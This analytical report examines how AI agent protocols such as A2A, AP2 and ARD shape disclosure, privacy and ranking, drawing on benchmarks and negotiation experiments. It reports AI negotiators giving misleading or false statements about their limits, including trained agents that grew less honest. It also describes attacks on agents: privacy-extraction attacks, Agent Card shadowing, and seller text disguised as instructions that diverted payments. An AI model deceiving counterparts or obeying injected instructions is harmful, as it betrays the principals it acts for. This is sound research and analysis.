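# Value choices in the protocols that AI agents use to deal with each other

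## What agent protocols do and how a technical rule can carry a value choice

AI agent protocols are shared technical rules for the messages that AI agents exchange with tools and with one another. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal, such as a traveller who wants a flight or the travel company that wants to sell one. Developers on both sides build to the same protocol, which specifies the messages an agent may send, their format and their order. Without one, developers have to write a custom connection for every pair of agents. The idea is older than the current systems. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond recall in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) that the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge described protocols as defining the "rules of encounter" between agents.

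A default is what happens when nobody specifies otherwise. Some defaults are written into a protocol, while others arise because the protocol has no rule on the matter, and these are easy to miss. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, encountered one of the second kind when they connected three specialist agents to their assistant through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent find another and delegate tasks to it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), A2A does not carry the identity of the person asking, so the specialist agent does not receive it unless developers add it themselves.

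### One exchange over A2A

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects, that June. Version 1.0 was finalized in March 2026. It changed so many details that Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0* (2026), considers almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, wrong at the level of individual fields. Rijo, in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), divides the basic flow into roughly five steps.

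In the traveller example, her agent is the client, which requests work, and the travel company's agent is the remote agent, which does it. The client first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that normally sits at a fixed address on the company's website. The card lists the agent's name, the addresses where it accepts requests, the login methods it supports and its skills, each with a description and often some sample requests. The company writes the card itself. Ghumare points out that other agents read the skills when deciding whether to send work, which makes the samples "closer to product copy than to documentation". A2A has no standard interface for a directory of agents, so the client must already know the company's web address or get it from somewhere else, such as a private registry.

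Next the client logs in and sends a message, which has a label for the sender's role and one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file or structured data. In an example in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the text is a request to book a flight.

The remote agent can answer a quick question immediately. For longer work it opens a task, A2A's unit of work, and gives it an identifier that both sides use. Only the remote agent can create that identifier, and a client that makes up its own gets an error.

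The task then moves through a set of states. In the flight example the client forgot to give a route, so the task goes to "input required" and the remote agent asks where the traveller wants to fly from and to. The client answers, quoting the same identifier, and work resumes. There are nine states altogether:

- "Submitted" and "working" mean that the job is under way.
- "Input required" and "authentication required" pause it until the client supplies something.
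- "Completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected" end it for good, and a finished task accepts no more messages.
- "Unspecified" is a placeholder for an unknown state.

"Rejected" means the remote agent has decided not to do the work, either at the start or partway through. The client can ask to cancel the task, but the remote agent only has to try to cancel it, and the attempt may fail.

By default, the client's call does not return until the task ends or pauses, but the developer can change this by setting a field called returnImmediately. The specification's general description of the send operation has the call returning at once, while its detailed rules make it wait. Ghumare and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same objects, both give waiting as the default. To avoid waiting, a client can check back periodically, keep a stream of updates open, or provide a web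 address where the remote agent can send notifications.

The result comes back as an artifact, which might be a document, an image or a block of data. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client can't see its tools, memory or plan. The client sees only the agent's card, the task's states and whatever the agent chooses to return.

### Where the other protocols fit

The travel company's remote agent probably has to query a seat database. For that it would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents reach tools and data that Anthropic released in November 2024. Separate protocols cover buying and paying. *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (2026), by Google employees Saboo and Overholt, shows how the protocols work together through the example of an agent managing a restaurant kitchen that is running short of salmon.

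| Layer | Protocol | What it standardises | In the restaurant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent to tool | MCP | Access to databases, email and other tools | The agent checks how much salmon is in stock |
| Agent to agent | A2A | Discovery, messages and tasks between agents | It asks remote agents for today's price and quality grade |
| Commerce | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Catalogues, checkout and orders | It orders ten pounds from a wholesaler |
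| Payment authority | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Mandates: signed records of what a user authorised | It shows that the purchase fell within limits the owner had set |

The layers overlap more than a table suggests. UCP messages can travel over MCP or A2A. Google's *Meet the A2Family* (2026) presents A2A as the cornerstone of a whole suite of protocols, and Google offers AP2 as an extension of it. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) argues that the landscape is a layered stack and that the protocols complement each other. That seems right between layers. Within a layer there is still rivalry, or has been. OpenAI and Stripe have their own Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol competed with A2A until it merged into A2A in August 2025. (Both of these go by the initials ACP, though they have nothing to do with each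 other.)

### The case that technical standards settle public questions

None of this looks political. A well-known line of scholarship holds that such things often are.

The political theorist Langdon Winner made this argument about technology in general in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He said the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and so to keep out the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. Later scholars have disputed that story, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway. Another of Winner's examples is more useful for protocols because he did not suggest that anyone had intended the harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was expensive and paid off only on big farms. The number of tomato growers in the state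 fell from around 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The machine suited some people far better than others, and the people it suited badly had no say in its design.

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, applied the argument to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He listed four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. A person can break a law and risk the penalty, or challenge it in court, whereas code prevents the act in the first place, often without the user knowing it was ever possible. Lessig worried that companies would come to make such rules without the checks that apply to legislators.

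*Protocol Politics* (2009), by the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis, is about IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. One method of forming these addresses included a serial number from the device's network hardware, so an observer could have followed a laptop from home to office to café. Engineers argued about this as a matter of privacy and then added a way to use temporary random addresses. They were debating a public question, how traceable people should be, in a forum that hardly anyone outside the field was watching.

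Bucknall and colleagues apply the argument that standards can be political to agent protocols. They write that decisions now about the protocols' design, security and governance "will shape who benefits, who bears the risks ...". They defend this claim mostly for security and for control of the standards bodies. They do not examine the message rules one at a time, so they leave open which of those rules are political.

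### The case that a protocol is a neutral pipe

Many people who build agent systems would reply that the value choices are made outside the protocols. MCP's promoters call it a "USB-C port for AI applications", and people don't hold a port responsible for the data that passes through it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) deliberately puts governance out of scope for both MCP and A2A and assigns it to a layer above them. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) calls the two protocols "useful carriers" that do not by themselves solve authorisation, policy or accountability.

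A2A's text supports this view. The same message format carries a weather question and a flight booking. Each agent's operator decides who may see which tasks, and the specification prescribes no particular model for doing so. Developers who need something more can write an extension. A respected engineering tradition also favours keeping the protocol between endpoints thin. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that many functions work properly only at the endpoints, where the application's needs are known. There is a moral argument for thin protocols too. A hospital and an advertising exchange can share one without first agreeing about privacy, whereas a thick protocol would impose its designers' answer on both.

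*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes a governance layer, called NetX, on top of MCP and A2A. The less governance those protocols appear to provide, the stronger the case for NetX, though that doesn't make the paper's reading of them wrong.

A thin protocol can still favor one side. When it leaves a question open, somebody's software has to do one thing or another once agents are running. The protocol is neutral if the two sides must settle the question together, but it favors one side if it lets that side decide alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists making permissions, identity and "responsibility boundaries" explicit among the benefits of protocols, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw a boundary of responsibility without deciding what each side is responsible for.

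A protocol that leaves a choice open can still lead to an outcome that favors some people over others. HTTP, the protocol of the web, originally had no encryption of its own. Website owners could add it, and Bucknall and colleagues date the standard way of doing so to 2000. Yet half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017, partly because certificates cost money and installation was difficult. Owners who didn't add encryption avoided that expense and work but left their visitors at risk of eavesdropping.

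### A test for embedded value choices

Both camps are right about some rules, so it helps to have a way to sort them. A design decision in a protocol is an embedded value choice if it shifts who benefits, reasonable people differ on it, and users cannot easily override it. All three conditions must hold. "Users" here means the principals on either side, since they live with the outcome.

A rule is a value choice in this sense only if reasonable people differ over it, which excludes some rules that affect who benefits. For example, A2A requires agents in real use to encrypt their traffic. This disadvantages eavesdroppers, and a user can't switch it off. But few people who book flights would take the eavesdropper's side, so the rule is not a value choice.

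Some protocol rules are easier to override than others. The rule that a client waits for its answer can cause trouble on long jobs, and Ghumare suspects it causes many mysterious timeouts, but a developer can reverse it with one field in the request. Departing from the A2A or MCP specification is much harder. Nobody has to follow either to the letter, but a developer who departs from one alone mostly loses partners. Bucknall and colleagues explain that a protocol becomes more useful to each adopter as others adopt it, which gives whoever writes the specification considerable power without any formal authority.

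A2A's rule on task history carries a value choice. The history is the stored list of messages from a task, and the remote agent decides which messages go into it. It may leave out messages sent before the task existed and passing remarks made during the work. A client that requests the history can set a maximum number of messages but no minimum, and the remote agent may return fewer than the maximum.

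Suppose the traveller's agent asked for a refundable fare, the remote agent replied in a message that the fare was refundable, and the ticket turned out not to be. The side that made the promise now keeps the shared record of it, which shifts who benefits. Reasonable people can differ about this, because storing everything costs money and accumulates personal data, and nobody needs a transcript of a weather question. Override is the least clear of the three conditions. The client can keep its own log, but then there are two records, and the standard message format has no field for a signature that would show which one is right. The specification lets the two sides agree on fuller storage outside the protocol, which two firms that trade every week can do, but a traveller's agent that met the seller a minute ago probably can't.

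The date format fails the test. In A2A's JSON messages, every timestamp must follow the international standard ISO 8601 and use Coordinated Universal Time. A traveller in Tokyo and an airline in Lisbon both have to convert, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Engineers might argue about whether to preserve local time, which can matter for a deadline like "end of the day", but anyone who needs the local time can write it in the message, and an app can show whichever time its user prefers. As with driving on the left, having a rule matters much more than which rule it is. The choice of whose clock supplies the time could well pass the test, however, because the remote agent records the task's status using its own time, which could matter in a dispute over a missed deadline.

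A rule can favour one principal without being the procedure that combines both principals' preferences. Whether agent protocols have also become that procedure is a separate question. An aggregation mechanism is any procedure that turns several people's conflicting preferences into one outcome, whether or not anyone designed it to. An election is designed for this, but a bakery queue also does it when it gives the last loaf to whoever arrived first.

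## Disclosure: what agents reveal about themselves and the people they serve

Two agents can reach an outcome that suits both their principals only if each learns something about what the other side wants. How much they learn depends partly on the protocol. A2A requires an agent that offers services to publish some facts about itself, allows it to share others only with callers who have logged in, and lets its operator decide whether to disclose the rest. It places much less control on what an agent reveals about the person it works for.

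### What an A2A agent shows, and to whom

Anyone can normally fetch an Agent Card without logging in. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to describe the agent and its skills, but the field for the provider, meaning the organisation behind the agent, is optional. An operator can therefore comply with A2A without disclosing who runs the agent. The web address gives the client a clue, but the domain may belong to a hosting company or a reseller. The digital signature that lets a client check that nobody has altered the card is also optional.

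An operator can also write an extended card, which only authenticated callers may fetch. It can list extra skills, usage limits or settings for a particular customer, and different callers may get different versions. An airline could use it to show corporate customers a skill for negotiating group fares. The traveller's agent would see from the public card that an extended one exists, but A2A gives it no way to find out what other callers get. The two cards don't have to differ, and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes an extended card identical to the public one.

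The client doesn't need a card. Each message labels its sender with one of two roles, "user" for the client's side and "agent" for the remote side. The traveller's assistant and a competitor's bot collecting prices would both appear as "user". The login shows which account is calling, but A2A handles logins outside its messages. A request also doesn't name the skill the client wants, so the remote agent has to infer it from the text, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents.

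A remote agent must not reveal that a task exists to a caller who isn't allowed to see it. It should answer "not found" whether the task doesn't exist or the caller lacks access. Ghumare explains that giving different answers would let an attacker discover tasks by guessing. The rule is sensible but has a small drawback. A traveller whose booking record has disappeared can't tell from the error whether the company deleted the record or cut off her access.

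### Opaque execution

In A2A, "opaque execution" means keeping an agent's tools, memory and plan hidden from the other side. Ghumare adds the underlying AI model to the list of what is hidden from a client. An operator may choose to reveal any of this, but a client can't require it.

Opacity most obviously benefits vendors. An airline can offer an agent to the public without exposing the agent's instructions, the airline's suppliers or how it sets fares. Opacity also makes it easier to connect agents built by strangers. Eon's engineers turned to A2A partly because a customer might want to connect an agent whose source code Eon would never see.

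Users benefit too. The traveller's assistant may keep in its memory her calendar, her medical needs and the highest fare she would pay, and the airline's agent can't read that memory. For a buyer, this may be the protocol's most valuable protection.

The Agent Card has no field for commissions or for the party to whom the agent owes loyalty, which is a problem for anyone who needs to know whose interest an agent serves. If the travel company's agent recommends a hotel, the traveller's agent receives the same artifact whether the hotel best suits her dates or pays the company a commission. Likewise, the travel company can't tell whether the traveller's assistant is shopping for her or steering her towards its developer's partners.

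Several groups are working on the narrower problem of proving who published an agent. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A signature guards against that kind of tampering. AGNTCY goes further with badges, signed credentials that contain the Agent Card and let a company with no prior relationship to the publisher verify where the card came from. AGNTCY adds that trusting the publisher is a separate decision from verifying it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, favours extending existing login standards such as OAuth over inventing a new protocol. Any of these methods could help the traveller's agent establish which company it is dealing with, but none of them would reveal the commission.

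Opaque execution is an embedded value choice by the test in the previous section. It gives an advantage to whoever has something to hide, reasonable people differ about how much secrecy a seller deserves, and the other side can't override it except by refusing to deal. That doesn't make it a bad choice. Revealing an agent's internals would help less than it might seem, because a plan the operator chooses to publish is still only the operator's account of what its agent is doing.

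### The missing asker

The best practical evidence of what A2A leaves out comes from Eon's account, which the Agentic AI Foundation published in August 2026. It describes the experience of one company that was still using version 0.3, but Eon's engineers checked their main complaint against version 1.0.

Eon's assistant answers questions about a company's data. Some terms in those questions, such as "active customer", can vary in meaning by team and region, so the right answer depends on who is asking. When a question reaches a remote agent without information about who asked it, the agent answers as if it came from a generic service account.

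As a workaround, the engineers put the user and session into A2A's context identifier, which is meant for grouping related messages. The remote agent extracted them and read the data catalogue with that user's permissions. This works because Eon controls both agents. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to supply their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them, information a client wouldn't have when first contacting an unfamiliar agent. The engineers would like A2A to have a dedicated place for the requesting user's identity.

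The engineers considered provenance, the record of where an answer came from, a bigger gap in A2A. In their example, a colleague who receives an answer like "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" can't check it without knowing which records the agent counted and how. A2A didn't carry enough of this information, so they wrote an extension that sends the supporting context with the text. They say they would still choose A2A again.

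Of the two fields, provenance seems mostly right for A2A to add. People who rely on an answer would gain, and the vendor would lose a little secrecy.

Whether to include a field identifying the requester is a harder choice. Inside one company, nearly everyone wants the remote agent to know who is asking. But when a traveller deals with an airline, the airline could use the buyer's identity to decide what to charge. Firms that need the field can add it by agreement, as Eon did, but a traveller couldn't remove a field that the protocol required. Leaving it out therefore looks more defensible for markets than for use inside a company, although the omission will matter less if marketplaces make agents identify themselves anyway.

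### AP2's rule of least data

A2A's rules on personal data are general. Agents must obey data protection law, and they should limit what they log and offer users a way to have their data deleted. These rules apply after the data has arrived, and the message format doesn't limit what the sender can include.

Under AP2, the payment protocol, each party should see only the data "absolutely necessary for them to perform their roles". AP2 divides a purchase among several roles. A shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order, a credential provider supplies the means of payment, the merchant fulfils the order, and a processor handles the payment. The user consents on a "trusted surface", such as a secure screen, and the card network and issuer also take part. AP2 uses selective disclosure to keep sensitive card data away from the shopping agent. This is a stronger safeguard than telling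 the agent to be discreet, because nobody can trick an agent into revealing a card number it never had.

One weak point is that AP2 limits what each role sees, but a single company can hold several roles and so see more of the information. For example, a merchant can also be the credential provider, and the company behind the shopping agent can also run the trusted surface.

The second is the word "necessary". AP2 lets a user sign instructions for an agent to carry out later, and one of its examples is to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The signed mandate contains these conditions. A merchant has a reason to see them, since it needs to know whether it can fulfil the order. But if it sees the spending limit before quoting a price, it learns the most the buyer will pay. Whoever decides that this number is necessary for the merchant's role therefore also influences the price.

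### How much agents give away

An agent can still reveal in conversation what the protocol hides. Researchers who test for this often rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects her doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to her employer. A list of forbidden words is therefore not enough, because the same fact can be acceptable in one message and violate privacy in another.

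*ConVerse* (2025) tests how much of a user's personal data an assistant reveals when it deals with an external agent on travel, property or insurance. It includes 12 user profiles and 611 privacy attacks, in which the external agent asks for information over several turns and gives plausible reasons for wanting it. Some of the details are unrelated to the task, some are related but private, and some are useful enough that the assistant should share a less specific version. For instance, a travel agent may need to know that a customer can't manage stairs, but not her diagnosis. The attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and the more capable models completed more of the work but also leaked more.

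Those rates come from deliberate attacks on 2025 models, so they don't show how often agents leak information in ordinary dealings. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents in scenarios built from everyday requests, though the agents were operating a computer for someone rather than talking to other agents. Twelve disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of their scenarios, and six did so in more than 80%.

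Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of cases while refusing only 1.7% of requests. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it refused many requests. An agent's success at completing tasks was only weakly related to how much it leaked, so users can't infer much about an assistant's discretion from its competence. If models differ similarly when dealing with other agents, two travellers using the same protocol could reveal very different amounts of information depending on which model each used.

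Some of the hardest cases involve no attacker. In one example from the first version of *MAGPIE* (2025), a team leader's agent negotiates for computing resources with the agent that allocates them. To make its case, it reveals private constraints on the team's staff, which could lead employees to complain. The second version of *MAGPIE* (2025) consists of 200 negotiations in which the private facts matter to the task. Each can be solved if the agents know each other's private information, so an agent that says nothing protects its principal's privacy but may lose the deal.

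These leaks can be hard for the principal to notice, because a user sees the final booking and perhaps never reads the agents' messages that led to it. For this reason, *AgentLeak* (2026) measures leaks in the channels between agents separately.

One remedy is to send less by design. In the meeting-scheduling example in *MNC* (2026), each person's agent knows why its principal is busy, but the coordinator needs only one time that everyone can make. *MNC* proposes a policy that limits both what an agent discloses and what the recipient may do with it later. The application or its policy authority issues the rules, and the agent that receives the data cannot influence them.

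A2A has no equivalent. A remote agent can move a task to "input required" and ask for anything it likes, including the traveller's budget. The standard message has no fields for why the agent is asking, how long it may keep the answer, or what else it may do with it. Developers could add these through an extension, but both sides would have to adopt it. Until they do, the limits on how the agent uses the answer depend on the law and its operator's policy.

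### What one disclosed number can do to a price

In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants told their agents what prices they hoped to receive or were willing to pay, then left the agents to close 186 deals. An agent needs this kind of information to do its job, but its principal would not want the other side to have it.

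Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept as little as 60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have 40 units of gain to divide. If both limits stay private, their agents may settle on the midpoint of 80, or they may fail to agree because either can hold out for too much. The table assumes that they agree.

| What the agents know | How they settle | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
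| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither knows the other's limit | They split the difference | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The seller's agent knows the buyer's limit | The seller makes a final offer | Just under 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 40 |
| The buyer's agent knows the seller's limit | The buyer makes a final offer | Just over 60 | Almost 40 | Almost 0 |

The bicycle and the two people are the same in every row. In the second row, the seller's agent can ask for 99, and the buyer's agent does better by accepting than by refusing. This result requires both disclosure and the seller making the final offer, because a buyer who could make a counteroffer would still have some leverage.

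Erdogan and colleagues ran something close to this with ten models. In one version of their bargaining game, one side made a single offer that the other could only accept or reject. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the gain when the agents knew only that a mutually beneficial price existed, and 97.3% when they knew both limits. For the bicycle, those shares would mean prices of about 87.50 and about 99. When GPT-5.1 sellers received the offer instead, their share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. With up to six messages and both limits known, GPT-5.1 sellers who opened took a much smaller share, 74.5%, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7%.

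Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries, with the same model playing both sides. In some trials one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only a range for its opponent's. The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gain in every model, although theory predicts that the informed side should win. Not knowing its opponent's limit, the uninformed agent made bolder opening demands than the informed agent, which also conceded more.

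The difference in rules probably explains part of this. In the grocery trials, both agents made offers at the same time for up to six rounds, and once the offers crossed, the price was their midpoint. Neither agent could make a final offer, and an agent that opened boldly got a better price.

However, a buyer would be unwise to count on an informed seller holding back. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gain. As a buyer that knew the seller's limit, it moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the gain at stake, or 18 units on the bicycle. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the buyer's side could afford, and its untrained opponent agreed to deals at a loss. A company whose agent negotiates thousands of sales has a strong incentive to train it this way. Training also made the agents less honest.

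An agent that keeps its user's spending limit secret can still reveal it through its offers. In an example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), Alice's agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000, which cryptography hides from the insurer. Her agent makes large concessions at first, then smaller ones, and then levels off. A sophisticated insurer can work out from this pattern that her limit is close to $3,000. Adding controlled randomness to the offers made such inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded. A2A doesn't standardise how agents bargain, so this protection depends on the developer of Alice's agent.

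### Would more disclosure be better?

The main argument for disclosing more is trust. A traveller can't hold anyone to account if she doesn't know who was behind the agent that misled her, and a marketplace can't spot a seller running fifty fake competitors if all fifty cards leave out the provider. Secrecy also makes lying easy. In the grocery trials, an AI judge scored the informed agents' honesty about their own limits between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true. Some statements were outright false, including a Claude Opus 4.7 seller's claim that its minimum price was about a dollar higher than it really was.

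More information can also help agents find better deals. When Erdogan and colleagues had agents trade ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models achieved larger total gains with exact knowledge of each other's preferences than with a simple ranking, because there were so many possible swaps to compare. In auctions, however, exact knowledge led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. Total gains for Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. A protocol that required the same level of disclosure for every kind of exchange would therefore reduce the gains from some of them.

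The arguments from trust and fraud are strongest for disclosing whom an agent works for and who pays it, and much weaker for disclosing what its principal would accept. People already make this distinction with human agents. In many places an estate agent must tell buyers that she acts for the seller, but nobody expects her to reveal the lowest price the seller would take. Forcing her to reveal it would stop her from lying about it, but would ruin her client's bargaining position.

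A2A could draw the same line by making the provider field compulsory and adding a field for payments that might bias the agent. The change would be modest and would leave opaque execution intact. It would disadvantage some operators, such as hobbyists who would rather not attach their names to an agent and companies whose commissions are trade secrets. Operators would also fill in the new field themselves, so a dishonest one could leave out a commission, and its card would look just like an honest competitor's unless somebody checked it and could impose a penalty.

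## Priority: which agents are found, heard and chosen first

The traveller's agent has to find sellers, decide which to contact, and choose among their offers. A seller with the best fare can lose at any of these steps. A2A standardises how agents describe themselves but has no rule for ranking them, so whoever runs the directory or builds the agent that chooses makes that decision.

### How one agent finds another

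A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways for a client to find an Agent Card. The client can fetch the card from a known web domain, use details of particular agents that its developer entered in advance, or search a registry of cards for agents with a given skill.

A registry is the only one of these that lets a client compare agents it doesn't already know. A2A has no standard interface for registries and no rule about the order of their results. A registry may also return different agent cards to different callers, so two travellers who ask for the same flight could get different lists.

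A2A has one ranking rule, which applies within a single agent's card. The agent lists its connection methods in order of preference, and Ghumare explains that the client uses the first one it supports. A2A has no similar rule for choosing between rival agents.

If no registry ranks the agents, the choice depends heavily on what companies write on their own cards, and each company has a reason to describe its agent's skills broadly. An airline that offers on its card to "find the best flight to anywhere" might get more requests than one that accurately lists its twelve routes. The card has no field for independent reviews, which could correct such overly broad descriptions.

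### How ARD handles ranking

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed standard for finding agents and tools. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, set out its search rules in a May draft, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*. The August version, *ARD Specification*, is still a proposal.

Under the May draft, a company publishes a catalogue of its agents on its own domain, and registries index it. A client sends a registry a request in ordinary language, such as "find me a flight booking agent". The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. Each registry calculates its own scores and sets the minimum score an entry needs to be returned. Companies can add sample requests to their entries, and registries can use these for ranking, so a seller's own text can affect its position.

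By default, a registry returns ten results per page and merges in results from other registries. The draft has no method for putting the scores of different registries on a common scale. If one registry tends to give higher scores, its entries could rise to the top of a merged list for that reason alone. A client can avoid this by turning merging off or by asking for a list of other registries and querying them itself.

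Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat the relevance score as a rating of trust or safety, but they don't prescribe how to calculate the score. According to an early introduction to the standard, also titled *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, ARD "deliberately leaves ranking, hosting, business model, and invocation open", and a client should expect different answers from different services.

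There is a good case for letting registries set their own rankings. A hospital and a hobbyist need different lists, and a single compulsory formula would give whoever wrote it power over every seller. Sellers would also learn to game it. Competition between registries could be a better check on bad rankings, if clients have several to choose from.

API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that studies software interfaces, found four registries in July 2026, none of which referred clients to a registry run by anyone else. Across 37,751 reachable domains, only nine publishers had put up a catalogue. More may do so, because Southern (2026), in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*, reports that Google's tool for checking websites now includes an ARD test.

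More registries would not by themselves give the traveller a choice. The project's *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* introduction lets the system's designer decide what to search, when to search and what to do with the results. For most people that designer is the company behind their assistant. A traveller who dislikes the ranking may have no setting to change and may not know that a registry was involved.

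Her assistant may also see only the top two or three results, which are all that go into the model's prompt, according to the draft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. A seller in fourth place would then have no chance to make an offer, however good its price.

### Paid placement

The May draft of ARD has no rule on paid placement. It requires results to be in order of relevance, so a registry that sold the top position outright would arguably break the standard. But outsiders would struggle to prove it, because the registry calculates relevance by its own method. A registry could also make money without changing its relevance scores, for instance by charging companies to be in its index.

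The standard search result has no field that marks an entry as sponsored. A registry could add a label, since ARD allows custom data, but a client built by someone else wouldn't be designed to look for it. Web search had a similar problem, and in 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission's staff urged search companies to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest.

A "sponsored" label could work better for agents than for people, who often overlook it. A developer could have an agent ignore every sponsored entry, or accept one only if it beats the best unsponsored offer. As with a field for commissions, a dishonest registry could leave the label blank, so somebody would have to check that sponsored entries are labelled.

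The Agent Name Service, an open standard for identifying and finding agents, has its own ranked search. It joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). GoDaddy's *Agents* documents an interface in which a search returns ranked results, but a request for one agent's record returns details about trust without the ranking scores. A company therefore can't learn from its own record why a competitor came first.

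Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* includes which capability to use among the questions that agents need answered. ARD gives clients a standard way to ask this question but leaves the answer to each registry. Google helped write the standard and sells a registry to businesses. ARD would not stop Google from favouring its own services, though these two roles are not evidence that it does.

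### Magentic Marketplace

The most detailed experiment on what happens after the search is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. They built a simulated market of AI agents, in which assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

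A customer might have wanted a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searched the market and got back the names and descriptions of some restaurants. It could then message them to ask about prices and amenities. Restaurants replied with text or with a formal proposal listing items and prices, and the customer's agent accepted a proposal by paying. Restaurants could not search for customers.

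The researchers measured consumer welfare, which is the total benefit to customers from all purchases. For each purchase:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. If flautas cost $11 on average, the customer values a suitable meal at $22. She gains $12 from a restaurant that has everything she asked for and charges $10. If her agent pays $9 to a restaurant without the live music she asked for, she loses $9.

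This is a harsh measure, since most people would get some value from dinner without a band. It also leaves out the sellers' profits and the time the customer spends waiting.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and two versions of Qwen3. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the proprietary models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest matching menu and ignoring amenities.

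The researchers then varied how many search results the assistants received. Increasing the number from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

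This complicates the case against short lists. Sending an assistant only three results protected it from confusion, but also gave more power to whoever picked them. The near-perfect scores came when the researchers picked the results, knowing exactly what each customer wanted and earning no commission.

Sellers could also try to influence the choice through their descriptions, which play much the same role as the skills text in an Agent Card. Some cited fake awards or reviews, and others inserted text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulative seller.

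### The first-proposal bias

The largest effect Bansal and colleagues report came from the order of replies. Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. The researchers describe this as a 10 to 30 times advantage for response speed over quality.

That figure compares how often agents chose the first and third proposals, and a ratio like this becomes unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. The ratio was much smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, at about 4.5, because it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The researchers also don't describe a trial in which the later proposal was better by a known amount. The experiment therefore shows that agents rarely waited to compare offers, but not how much better a late offer would have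 to be to win.

The order of the search results mattered far less. When three businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but the small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time.

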